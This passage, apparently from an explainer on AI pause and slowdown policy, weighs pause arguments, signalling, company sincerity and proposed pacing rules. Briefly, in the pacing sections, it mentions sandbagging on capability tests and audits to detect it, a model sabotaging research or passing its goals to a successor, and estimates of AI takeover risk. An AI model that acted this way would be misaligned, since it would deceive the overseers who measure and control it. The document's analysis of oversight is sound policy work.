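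The obvious reply is that, within one country, the government can require a pause by law, so that companies no longer face a prisoner's dilemma. Carlsmith is more hopeful about this than about restraint between countries, though still fairly pessimistic overall. Governments already require detailed safety evidence from airlines and nuclear plants, and he thinks a company that might kill everyone should have to provide at least as much. A law would not stop every illegal lab, but a lab that has to hide from its own government will struggle to hire people and buy chips.

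David Sacks, who chairs the US president's council of science advisers, wrote in a September 2026 post that if Dario Amodei wants to stop, he should stop, and not pretend that he needs anyone's permission, a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel", or a government approval process. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) endorsed the post and quoted it at length. Sacks argues that the market already rewards caution. A company whose model enables a damaging cyberattack faces enormous liability, and customers dislike models that do things nobody authorised, so he considers giving up some power for reliability good business.

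Liability works for harms that a company can survive and pay for. It fails for the largest ones, because a lawsuit cannot recover more than the company owns, and after an extinction there would be nobody to sue. It also doesn't resolve the companies' complaint about competition, since a firm that slows down alone may lose its customers long before a rival's accident shows that slowing down was right. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei's answer, that companies should face regulation in addition to liability, and agrees with it.

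No authority above national governments can change the rules they compete under. Carlsmith accepts that democracies could lose their lead in a pause, either because they regulate themselves while authoritarian states do not, or because an international agreement gives those states time and information to catch up. He thinks AI safety advocates have been too unwilling to admit this. A treaty could in principle keep every country at its current level, but if democracies are ahead when it begins, any cheating or leaking is likely to shrink their lead. How much that matters depends on how likely it is that anyone could control a superintelligence, because if nobody could, it would make little difference who built it first.

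### Delayed benefits

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he knows that people can die when a cure is delayed. If he is right about the benefits of AI, people who would otherwise have lived will die during a pause.

Carlsmith compares those deaths with the lives that a pause might save. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. Even on the very generous assumption that safe superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths, a year's delay would be worth it for people alive today if it reduced the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. He thinks that would be easy to achieve for at least the first few years, while researchers are still making the simpler discoveries.

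The philosopher Nick Bostrom did a similar calculation in 2026 and was less favourable to long delays. Considering only the interests of people alive now, he concluded that a pause of a few years at most might be worthwhile, once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe. He assumed that people have 40 years left on average and so used a yearly death risk of 2.5%, which Carlsmith thinks is much too high. On both accounts, the initial danger matters less than how quickly a pause reduces it. Even if superintelligence built today were 99% likely to kill everyone, waiting ten years would be pointless if the risk were still 99% at the end.

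Counting future generations changes the result considerably. If the aim is for humanity to survive at all, the relevant risk of waiting is that something else, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, destroys civilisation first. Carlsmith puts that risk at about 0.1% a year, so a pause would need to reduce AI risk by only a tenth of a percentage point a year to be worthwhile. Alexander is much gloomier about a world without AI. In *Pause For Thought*, he gave it a better than even chance of ending in death or severe decline within a century, compared with about a 20% chance that AI destroys the world. He still thought short, well-timed pauses could be worthwhile.

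These calculations support a pause of some years better than they support PauseAI's demand for one that lasts until safety is assured. If the total risk had fallen to 1%, further delay could remove at most one percentage point. At 0.75 points a year, that would justify about 16 months of waiting for the sake of people alive today. Carlsmith objects to advocates who want a pause even when the risk is that low, or who want formal proof of safety before lifting one.

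Governments might not end a pause at the right time. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a 2023 debate that several moratoria meant to be temporary had become permanent, including the one on above-ground nuclear tests. Nuclear power is an even closer parallel, because US regulators never banned it but nearly ended the construction of new plants for decades.

A pause on frontier training would leave existing AI in place, and developers could probably do a lot of medical research with narrower systems. But Carlsmith expects narrower systems to replace less of what the most capable models could do than advocates of narrow AI hope. The financial cost is easier to see. Axios reported in July that about 40% of the US stock market was tied to AI, which helps explain why politicians might hesitate, though a catastrophe would also wipe out the value of those shares.

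### Government power

Belrose thought that a world body strong enough to enforce a pause could become a permanent tyranny, which she considered an existential catastrophe in itself. Carlsmith's main worry about restraint is the concentration of power. He is less concerned about national regulators, because a regulator can decide what may go ahead without controlling the technology. For example, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft but does not build them.

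That separation is harder to maintain between rivals. Before approving a new American model, an international inspectorate might need to see how it works, and the United States would fear that some inspectors would pass the details to China. Governments might therefore prefer a single shared project, or a single dominant country that enforces the pause through military superiority. Either would concentrate a great deal of power. Pausing research into better algorithms would be worse still, because making sure nobody was doing it in secret would require surveillance that Carlsmith finds much scarier than monitoring chips.

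In the 2023 debate, David Manheim replied that most treaties do some good without working perfectly, and that none has yet led to global tyranny. Alexander thought it "silly to worry about world dictatorships", because global treaties normally fail by going unsigned or not working. He expected voters who dislike AI to stop supporting a ban once it interfered with their laptops. He is probably right about the voters. But if people would not put up with the controls that a long pause needs, the pause is unlikely to become a tyranny mainly because it would collapse first, which strengthens the objection that a pause is infeasible.

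Racing has its own dangers for liberty. Quintin Pope argued in the same debate that AI centralises power by default, because it gives rulers and corporations servants who are more loyal and efficient than people. A country or company that won the race could end up with more power than any inspectorate. Carlsmith suggests that a pause might help protect liberty by giving societies time to adapt their checks and balances. He also suggests that its designers could divide oversight among several bodies and give their powers an expiry date. But he does not claim to know whether the overall effect would be good, and thinks people who want a pause for safety reasons shouldn't assume it would be.

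### Political support spent too early

Pausing before the public can see the danger might make a later pause harder to get. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) argued that some of the least sensible voices dominated the discussion of AI risk in 2023 and 2024, calling for extreme measures without the evidence to justify them. He thought a backlash was inevitable. By 2025, he wrote, politicians were more interested in AI's opportunities than its risks, even though the real danger was getting closer. He recommended starting with limited rules and adding stronger ones if the evidence supported them.

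It is hard to tell how much of that backlash the campaigners caused. Governments had plenty of other reasons to become enthusiastic about AI, including investment and rivalry with China. If the early calls did use up political support, it came back quickly. In a February 2026 Pew poll cited in the philosophy teacher's post, 63% of Americans said AI was advancing too fast and 2% said too slowly. By July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies were asking for tools to slow AI development, and in September Amodei asked for a slowdown himself.

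His argument still applies to calls that tie a pause to a specific prediction. If campaigners say that the next model will be catastrophic and it is merely useful, opponents will remember the failed prediction, as LeCun remembers the warnings about GPT-2. PauseAI would answer that treaties take years and that campaigners who wait for proof will start too late. Which risk is greater depends on how soon dangerous systems arrive.

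### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

In his November essay, Amodei rejected a pause because he believes that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that it can be built safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe it could not build AI safely. These are mostly reasons why a pause would be undesirable. Only the first bears on whether a pause is feasible, and only if authoritarian states would refuse to join or would cheat.

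A slowdown fits these reasons better than a halt because the benefits would continue and the United States could stay ahead. In September Amodei wrote that even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. In November he went further, writing that people could make the risks "very small" with the right choices.

Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and says he has to because Anthropic's whole strategy depends on careful developers being able to make AI safe. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes an alternative on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international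 slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

In the stag hunt, a US pause would be a first move meant to make China think the United States is more likely to cooperate. It could work if China's leaders fear losing control of AI and doubt American intentions. It would achieve much less if they think they can win the race and control what they build, though the United States could resume development before losing its whole lead.

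Lifland and Amodei disagree most about how long alignment will take. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China, so he sees no way to do it without an international agreement. If a year or two is enough, the US could slow down as Amodei wants and still keep its lead. But if Lifland is right, the lead will run out before the research is finished. Anthropic will then have to decide whether to keep Amodei's promise to stop, which he made nine months after the company dropped a similar promise from its safety charter.

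## The case for calling for a pause as a signal

Someone can believe that governments will not agree to a pause any time soon and still think people should ask for one. Some readers of the 2023 debate that Scott Alexander summarised complained that the debaters had overlooked this. The debaters had treated a pause as a way to slow a technical process and argued about whether it would work. One reader pointed out that asking for a pause also shows that the person asking takes the danger extremely seriously, and that the public would struggle to understand someone who warned of extinction but did not want anyone to stop. Another thought the demand could give people an obvious position to unite around and make reckless AI development shameful, even if it never became law.

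People who take this view judge a call for a pause by all its effects, so they can consider it worthwhile even if no pause follows. This makes the view hard to refute, because a campaigner can count almost any later event as a success. Separating the ways a call might help makes the view easier to test.

### How a call could help if nobody pauses

Most simply, a call for a pause shows people who do not follow AI that many of those who build or study it are worried. Most voters and politicians cannot judge an argument about training methods, but they can notice who is making it. An anonymous Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 wrote that many people outside the leading companies "still think the capabilities might be marketing". Inside those companies, the employee said, people were debating whether AI would advance beyond human control in two years or in four.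 Axios noted that the campaign to slow AI had once been made up of sceptics, academics and opponents of local data centres, and that co-founders and chief scientists were now joining it. A demand to stop also gives some idea of how worried the people making it are, since someone only mildly concerned might ask for more transparency but probably wouldn't ask for a halt.

A call can also create common knowledge. Suppose most researchers at a company want to slow down, but each thinks the others are happy with the pace. Each keeps quiet, and the others take that silence as agreement. A confidential survey might show that 80% want to slow down, but each researcher could still wonder whether the others had seen the result. A public list of signatories removes that doubt, because everyone can see it and knows that everyone else can too.

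John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed the 2026 statement because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought that coordination would become possible once people in China, the United States and the labs saw that "all the rest of us also think we need to slow this down". Such common knowledge matters most if the AI race is a stag hunt, in which players stop only when they are confident enough that the others will.

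The statement did only part of this job. When 1,134 people had signed, 533 of them worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. Only 18 worked at all other companies combined, so the list gave little evidence of opinion in Chinese labs. Of the signatories, 267 were anonymous, so their colleagues could count them but not identify them. The statement also called only for tools for slowing down, so an engineer who sees a colleague's name on the list still does not know whether that colleague would stop work.

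Campaigners may also hope to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians can support without seeming extreme. If a large group demands a total halt, compulsory inspections may start to look moderate. Researchers who study social movements call this a radical flank effect. The effect can also hurt moderate reformers, if the public associates them with the radicals. Amodei thinks something like that happened after the early calls for a pause.

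In 2023, Connor Leahy, then head of the AI start-up Conjecture, and a co-author called Gabe described a case of the first kind. They complained angrily that ARC, a safety research group, had presented companies' voluntary safety policies as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. The demand for a moratorium made the policies look more reasonable, but the policies also gave people an argument against a moratorium, since they seemed to offer an acceptable way to continue. This result should please campaigners who would settle for better safety policies, but those who think only a halt can prevent extinction have helped make an alternative more appealing.

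Finally, a call might reassure rivals. A Chinese government that wanted to slow down might fear that American companies would use the opportunity to get further ahead. An American company that promises to stop if others verifiably do the same is trying to remove that fear. Words alone are weak evidence, because a company that planned to race would also want its rivals to think it was about to stop. Reassurances are in one respect harder to make believable than threats. Someone who really intends to carry out a threat may lose nothing by announcing it publicly, whereas a country that wants to reassure a rival usually has to give up something that would be useful even if its intentions were good, such as part of its lead. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, a political science paper, points out that failing to send a credible signal can lead to war.

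In *We're Not Ready*, Holden Karnofsky (2023), then at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, tentatively supported a US law against training runs larger than those behind the best existing models. He thought such a law would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first, no other country had yet joined, and developers could keep improving chips and algorithms. His reason was "the strong signal this moratorium would send internationally" about how serious the threat was, which he hoped would help bring about proper enforcement and better protective measures. This was an exception to his general concern about campaigning for a pause. He wrote that there would be a global pause if everyone shared his views, but that campaigning for one might produce only a partial pause, which could be worse than nothing.

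Karnofsky had very low confidence in this judgment. He also disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and, through her, had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He thought a pause by executive order would be bad if enforcement was patchy and the next president was likely to cancel it. Signalling might account for some of the difference, though he did not offer that explanation. A law with broad public support is harder to reverse than an order, so a foreign government would learn more from it about what Americans were willing to give up.

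His argument is about a moratorium that a government has passed. It gives less support to a call for one, which is much easier to make.

### What signatories were trying to do

The best evidence about why people sign such calls comes from *Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), a paper two MIT students wrote for a university course. The students emailed the first hundred signatories of the 2023 pause letter whose addresses were public, along with nearly all the early signatories from MIT. They requested half-hour interviews and offered written questionnaires to people who had no time to talk. They received 37 contributions from 143 emails, and spoke to 21 of the signatories. The group included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and chief executives from five continents.

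Almost none of these signatories had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, did not believe that anyone who signed "would actually expect a six-month pause". Some liked the idea anyway. Peter Reiner, who works on the ethics of neuroscience, thought it would be wise to "give everybody a chance to breathe a bit". Others disagreed with the letter they had signed. Ricardo Baeza-Yates, a computer scientist, thought both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Moshe Vardi, another computer scientist, "disagreed with almost every line", and one anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter.

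They signed because they wanted to influence three groups of people:

- **Developers.** Reiner hoped that the letter "gives some cover to companies for being cautious", since a company that slowed down could point to it. He believed that companies had slowed a little, but admitted that nobody could know. Perilli doubted that people with a chance to build the first human-level AI would let a group of researchers get in the way.
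- **Regulators.** Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said that "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will."
- **The public.** Joe Kwon, who works on making models more reliable, would have been happy if the letter drew attention to the risks and to proposed regulations "even if the moratorium failed". Vardi valued it as the first public statement in which many technology leaders said that AI was too important to leave to the free market.

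So the signalling view describes the motives of many signatories, and isn't just an excuse that supporters invented after the pause failed to happen. The study is small, though, and about a quarter of the people contacted replied. Those with reservations may have been especially keen to explain themselves. Most of the interviews took place in late April and May, a month or more after the letter came out. By then it was clear that the labs were carrying on, and people who learn that something didn't happen tend to remember having expected it less than they did.

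Struckman and Kupiec's results also show a problem with using signatures to inform the public. The letter warned that people might lose control of civilisation, but a large majority of the participants did not expect anything so apocalyptic. Many worried more about misinformation, fraud, dangerous uses of AI by criminals and governments, or the power of a few large companies. A reader who concluded from the list that all these experts feared extinction would have been wrong about most of those in the study. But a vaguer, more accurate letter probably would not have attracted as much attention. Struckman and Kupiec credit the concrete proposal with bringing people together and starting hundreds of conversations.

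The 2026 statement avoided part of this problem by asking for less. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, correctly described it as a request for tools to slow AI down "if it ever becomes necessary". People who disagreed about whether to slow down could all sign it sincerely. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, feared every future he could see without a negotiated slowdown soon, and thought that "demonstrating broad agreement on this statement seems a valuable step". Danny Sawyer of Google, who expected pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, signed because he wanted somebody to plan it carefully in case a government attempted it in a crisis. Lauren Deason of Meta said people still needed to work out what pacing the frontier would mean.

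Schulman, Klingner and Clyde are unusual in mentioning what the statement itself might communicate. Most of the comments are about the speed of progress, competition between companies, or the need for an international agreement. Only about 70 signatories had commented publicly at that point, so the comments are weak evidence of the others' reasons.

The statement also gave campaigners evidence about their own prospects. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, called it the most important open letter in years and was more hopeful about humanity's survival because of it, partly because it showed that such a letter could win this much support.

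### Why a delay is better evidence than a warning

A company's warning may be sincere, or the company may just find it useful to say. To tell the difference, economists and political scientists look for costly signals, which are acts with a downside that an insincere person would be unlikely to accept. Game Theory 101's *Costly Signaling* gives the example of economic sanctions. Sanctions hurt the country that imposes them, so imposing them shows that a government cares about a dispute, because one that cared little would usually not bother.

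A costly delay can be much stronger evidence than a warning that a company is alarmed about its own technology. Suppose an observer thinks a company has a 30% chance of being truly alarmed. Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would be alarmed and 700 would not. If 90% of the alarmed companies issue warnings, and 60% of the others do too because warnings bring publicity or influence, the observer will hear 270 sincere warnings and 420 insincere ones. A company that warns therefore has a 39% chance of being alarmed. Now suppose that 30% of the alarmed companies would accept a costly delay to their next model, but only 3% of the others would. Then 90 alarmed companies and 21 others would delay, so a company that delays has an 81% chance of being alarmed.

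| What the observer sees | Alarmed companies, out of 300 | Other companies, out of 700 | Chance that the company is alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A warning | 270 | 420 | 39% |
| No warning | 30 | 280 | 10% |
| A costly delay | 90 | 21 | 81% |
| No delay | 210 | 679 | 24% |

The percentages are invented, but the method applies generally. A signal is informative when alarmed companies are much more likely to send it than others are, however much it costs. In this example, alarmed companies are one and a half times as likely as others to issue a warning and ten times as likely to delay. If 20% of the unalarmed companies also delayed, perhaps to fix a security problem, a delay would raise the observer's estimate only to 39%, the same as a warning would.

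OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face attack is limited evidence that it fears superintelligence, because a developer without that fear might also have stopped to find out what had gone wrong. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra at around the same time, so observers had to weigh his warning against a major product launch.

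The rows for companies that do nothing show that silence about the danger lowers the estimate from 30% to 10%. This is a bigger change in the odds than a warning produces, because nearly all alarmed companies speak up. It supports the 2023 readers who worried about how the public would interpret experts who feared extinction but didn't ask for a pause. Failing to delay lowers the estimate only to 24%, because most alarmed companies wouldn't delay either. In a race, they may think that stopping alone would hand the lead to someone worse.

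CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University that studies security and technology, applied this theory to AI in October 2023. Its researchers defined a costly signal more broadly, as something that will harm the sender if they back down or fail to do what they promised. A government or company can make a public commitment that would be embarrassing to break. It can spend money at the start, for example on building testing facilities, or accept a continuing burden, such as letting others track the chips in its data centres. It can also make investments that are expensive now but may pay for themselves in time, such as designing models that are easier to understand.

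Public commitments are the easiest of these signals to send, and they depend on somebody punishing a company that breaks them. Anthropic presumably lost some credibility when it dropped its promise to halt development, but that prospect evidently did not deter it. A new promise to stop should therefore persuade observers less than the first one did, unless it comes with a penalty for breaking it or a way to check compliance. CSET also warned that an audience can misread even a costly signal. A foreign official may not know how much a delay costs an American company, or whether the company is acting for its government.

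The same reasoning applies to individuals. Jacob Coxon signed the July 2026 statement. Signing was probably not very risky for him, because Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the statement and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording. Coxon resigned six weeks later, and giving up his job is much better evidence that he meant what he said.

A costly signal may convince an observer that AI developers are frightened, but the observer also needs some reason to trust their judgment about the danger. David Sacks told CBS News in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". If he is right, developers could be sincere and still overestimate the danger.

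### Campaigners who mean it

Many people who call for a pause would be annoyed to hear that they were only sending a signal. Holly Elmore left a career in animal welfare to campaign for a pause because she thought the public and governments might listen and act. PauseAI wants a treaty and has described in some detail what it should contain. If politicians decide that such people are just expressing concern, they can respond by expressing concern themselves, perhaps by holding a hearing or publishing a statement about responsible innovation. The campaigners would then have conveyed their concern without getting anything they asked for.

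Another argument concerns honesty. Leahy and Gabe accused many people in AI safety of wanting all progress towards human-level AI to stop but publicly asking for something milder, because they thought a stop was infeasible and feared looking extreme. Leahy and Gabe called this lying, even if nobody stated an outright falsehood, because hiding these beliefs would predictably mislead others. They said it also undermined those who did ask for a stop, since opponents could portray them as a small minority even among people who worried about AI. They added that people who felt constrained by the Overton window were helping to set it.

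That argument strongly supports speaking up if you want a pause, but it counts just as strongly against asking for one you don't want. An expert who signs a demand for a six-month halt while thinking it a bad idea also leads the public to believe something false. Asking for something you want is honest even if you probably won't get it, so Reiner, who liked the idea but did not expect it to happen, is easier to defend on this point than Vardi and Baeza-Yates.

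The most popular reply to Leahy and Gabe was that they had stretched the word "lying". The commenter compared it to wanting a minimum wage of $20 an hour but campaigning for $15 because it is more likely to pass. That is honest as long as the campaigner does not hide the preference for $20. The comparison works less well in reverse. Someone who wants $15 but demands $20 is haggling. If listeners know that campaigners haggle, they are not deceived, but the demand loses most of its force because they will subtract the difference. If they do not know, the demand works only by misleading them.

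Signatories can partly avoid this problem by explaining themselves. A letter with tens of thousands of signatures cannot match everyone's exact opinion, and readers generally understand that. Benjamin Rosman, a participant in Struckman and Kupiec's study, said that "you don't agree with everything when you sign a document like this", but he found that on average it matched what he believed. The public comments attached to the 2026 statement were a better solution, because readers could look up how Clyde's and Sawyer's views differed.

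Campaigners can also divide the work. If a radical flank makes moderate policies easier to pass, different groups can take the radical and moderate positions, each asking for what it really wants. For example, PauseAI can demand a treaty while other groups ask for inspections. This requires some restraint from the moderates, who may be tempted to mock the radicals to look reasonable, even though the radicals widened the range of acceptable policies for them.

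Calls that turn out to be mistaken could damage trust even more. Karnofsky worried that a temporary, partial pause might end partly because people felt its supporters had "cried wolf". Developers might then race ahead faster than if there had been no pause. A campaigner who sees the call mainly as a signal may be especially careless about this risk, because a dramatic demand gets attention immediately and the disappointment comes later.

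### Whether company leaders are sincere

Suspicion is strongest when the people calling for a slowdown run the companies that would have to slow down. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, a response to Amodei's September 2026 essay, the political communication scholar Dave Karpf (2026) accepted that Amodei's concern was genuine but argued that he put his commercial ambitions first. Anthropic was leading the race, had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares. Karpf observed that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public". Karpf also thought all the essay's proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would require its competitors to adopt testing and auditing that Anthropic already did.

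Karpf also noticed that nobody could read the essay neutrally. Readers who trusted Amodei would take it as responsible leadership, and those who did not would take it as salesmanship. One would expect this of a signal that is easy to send, because it hardly distinguishes sincere companies from insincere ones, so readers will mostly go on believing what they already believed.

The share sale is weaker evidence against Amodei than it first appears. Postponing it might cost Anthropic a lot of money without slowing any other developer, and a company that believes it has to stay at the frontier to influence the others needs that money. So an alarmed company might well sell shares. But Anthropic could use the same argument to excuse almost anything profitable. Observers should give the company more credit for actions that a merely ambitious competitor would not take.

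Sacks wanted that sort of evidence when he told the companies to slow down without waiting for Washington. In *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, Bolt (2026) approved of this as a test of whether the companies were serious. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) pointed out that the European Union had already adopted the kind of strict product liability that Sacks preferred to an approval system.

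Sacks is right that slowing down alone would be more convincing than publishing an essay. But a company that refuses may not have been bluffing, which is why failing to delay has such a small effect in the worked example. His test would be fairer if he asked the companies to accept something that hurt them without helping their rivals, such as a rule that applied to everyone and was toughest on the largest developers.

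He also accuses the companies of wanting regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit. On 17 October he wrote that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" was circulating in Congress, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). The bill would treat any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP as a frontier model. Sacks said that some of its ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley and harm start-ups.

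The threshold alone does not prove capture, because PauseAI used the same number in 2024 and has no AI products to protect. But a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper, and a large company can more easily afford the lawyers and testers it needs to comply. Sacks's complaint could be correct even if everyone at Anthropic who worked on the bill was sincere. Congress could address this by raising the threshold over time or exempting small companies. Some employees of AI companies share the worry. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support for *Pacing the Frontier* "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", because he opposed regulatory capture and distrusted what governments might do with such powerful technology.

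Karpf distrusts the companies as much as Sacks does, but he wants the government to write and enforce the rules without letting the industry design them. If the companies' warnings are partly self-serving, that is a good reason to be careful about adopting their bills, but not to ignore the danger, since academics with no AI company to promote asked for a pause in 2023, and Coxon kept warning people after giving up his salary.

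## Rules that slow development without stopping it

Daniel Eth, quoted in Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, compared AI development to a car. Pausing means stepping on the brakes, while pacing means not attaching a giant rocket engine, at least until someone can turn it off. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who signed *Pacing the Frontier*, said the slowdown he has in mind would be temporary and would still leave progress much faster than it is today. So some supporters of pacing want AI development to speed up, but by less than they expect without a slowdown.

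In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) argues that pacing is different from safety legislation. A government could slow AI down just to give legislators and the people who defend computer networks time to react, without telling companies how to make AI safe. He thinks even people who want rapid progress might support this, because a government badly frightened by AI could take the technology away from the industry altogether. But he considers most of the available mechanisms almost unworkable today. If nobody improves them, he expects politicians to resort to blunt measures, such as shutting down a lab or two.

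The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group for which Lifland wrote his reply to Amodei, had proposed specific rules for slowing development in August 2026. Its *How to pace the US frontier* describes four that the US government could impose on American companies: a temporary halt, minimum shares of compute for customers and for safety research, an age limit on the models that help with AI research, and a cap on risk. The group drafted them in about a week and called them tentative. It would start with the halt if dangerous capabilities seemed close, then replace it with either the compute shares or the age limit, and move to the risk cap once competent assessors existed.

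### Sending compute to customers

Under the halt, each company could use its compute only to run existing models for outside customers, and any chips that customers did not need would stand idle. This would pause frontier training, but the AI Futures Project wants it only as a stopgap until the government can enforce a rule that lets training resume. Inspectors would check that the work on a company's chips came from real customers, so they would not have to judge anybody's research.

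A company could prepare for the halt by stockpiling training data beforehand. During the halt, it could sell access to a friendly outside firm, which would use the model to produce and grade training data and then sell the data back. All of that compute would officially count as serving a customer. The AI Futures Project would therefore bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on anything they kept from serving customers. Engineers could still find ways to run models more efficiently, so some progress would continue. The halt would also stop safety research that needs a lot of compute, which is a serious drawback if the halt is meant to give safety researchers more time.

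The compute shares avoid that drawback. A company might have to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for published safety research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable, including training, experiments and the AI agents that help with both. Companies would still earn money from their existing models.

Inspectors would find the safety share harder to check than the customer share, because much research improves both safety and capabilities, and a company understands its own experiments better than a regulator does. The AI Futures Project proposes making companies publish the results and most of the code. A company that secretly used its safety share to improve its models would then be paying for experiments that also benefit its rivals. Inspectors could mostly check whether the company had published its work, without judging what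 the work was for.

But publication could make the research less useful. A company that had to publish everything might keep its best code and algorithms out of its safety experiments, so researchers would study systems unlike the ones that matter. The group suggests starting with a safety share of about 5%, allowing companies to withhold details such as a model's architecture, and raising the share to 25% once the arrangement works. It assumes even then the safety research would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would.

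The government would also measure the capabilities of the companies' models, including unreleased ones, and adjust the shares if progress was too fast. This would give companies a reason to make their models do badly on the tests, which researchers call sandbagging. Auditors could look for sandbagging by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether hidden ability appears, and by having other AI systems search the company's research records for signs of it.

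In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) developed the compute rule further for the same group in November. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, on what kind of chip and for how long. People and AI systems would sort the jobs into those that advance capabilities and those that do not. The company would publish the totals, and an independent auditor would verify them. In their example, a company spends 64% of its compute on capabilities research and 19% on customers. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay explosive growth in AI capabilities by about a year.

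This version depends on distinguishing between kinds of research, which the August proposal tried to avoid. Larsen and Dean admit that they cannot define capabilities research precisely and that there are many edge cases. A company could describe a borderline experiment as safety work, or hide some of its chips from the log.

A cap set as a percentage of compute also loosens as companies buy more chips. A company that cut capabilities research from 64% of its compute to 15% would be back to the original amount once its total compute had grown a little more than fourfold. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) suggests, among other options, capping research at 10% of what companies were spending on compute at the end of 2026, a limit that would not grow with the industry. Leicht thinks limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure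 and agree on, but also finds them fairly easy to game.

The think tank IFP proposes deciding in advance which kinds of automated AI research would be severely dangerous, and moving compute and staff away from that research only if companies start doing it. Those resources could then go into running models for the public and building new applications. People who worry about losing the benefits of AI may find this easier to accept, but it works only if someone notices in time that a company has started the dangerous research.

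### Holding back the newest models

The age limit targets recursive self-improvement more directly. The AI Futures Project suggests that companies use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. Companies could still train newer models and sell them to the public. A model would have no opportunity to sabotage research or give its successor its own goals until nine months after it finished training. The public could also use new models before those models helped build the next ones, so outsiders might spot problems the developer had missed.

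The rule slows research more when AI is improving faster. Suppose a new model's usefulness to researchers doubles every six months. A 60-day-old model is then about 79% as useful as the newest one, and a nine-month-old model about 35%. If usefulness doubled every month instead, a 60-day-old model would be only a quarter as useful as the newest. Someone who doubts that AI will speed up its own development should therefore expect the rule to do little harm, which might make the rule easier to agree on.

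An inspector has to check both how old a model is and what people use it for, and the age is easier to establish. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes that a developer send an auditor a hash of each version of a model before using it. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from the exact weights, and changing any weight will almost certainly change it. The auditor can record the date without seeing the weights, and can later check whether the model a company is running has completed its wait.

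Under this version of the proposal, the wait would start at about 10 days and could rise to 90. During that time, employees could test the model for safety but not use it for their other work. An auditor could allow earlier use in an emergency, for example if the company needed the new model to stop an older one that was already causing damage.

A company might claim that a new model was too small an improvement for the rule to cover. The proposal compares each model with the last one to complete its wait, so a company could not get around the rule with a series of small upgrades. A company would also face a penalty if a model it had called exempt turned out to be much more capable.

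The hash does not show what employees do with a model. They could ask a new model to test a safety idea, then use what they learned to improve the next model's capabilities. Inspectors would have to read records of the model's activity and decide whether it was helping with AI research, which the AI Futures Project thinks is feasible with some practice. If exceptions for safety work proved too easy to exploit, the group would remove them or allow safety research only on compute whose results the company must publish.

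### A cap on assessed risk

Limits on compute and new models slow AI projects whether or not they are dangerous. The AI Futures Project's August proposal therefore described a cap on risk as probably the ideal rule, if the government could run it well. Several independent assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an irreversible AI takeover over a coming period. The government would average their estimates and stop any company from exceeding a limit.

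Instead of slowing down, a company could stay under the limit by using a less efficient design whose reasoning people can read, or by paying for more monitoring. If the company caught a model trying to pass its goals to its successor, the limit would give it a strong reason to withdraw that model until it found a remedy, whereas a cap on compute would not.

The group illustrated the rule with invented numbers. It assumed that AI developed at full speed would take 18 months to go from automating all coding to outperforming top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75% chance of a takeover along the way. The group thought a good assessment regime might reduce that risk to about 40% while the United States stayed ahead of China. With three frontier companies, the average limit for each came to roughly 1% risk a month.

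If each company's risk stays at 1% a month and is independent of the others', the chance that all three get through one month without a takeover is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99, or about 97%. Over 18 months, that chance falls to 0.99^54, or about 58%, which leaves a 42% chance of a takeover. Over 36 months, the chance of a takeover is 66%.

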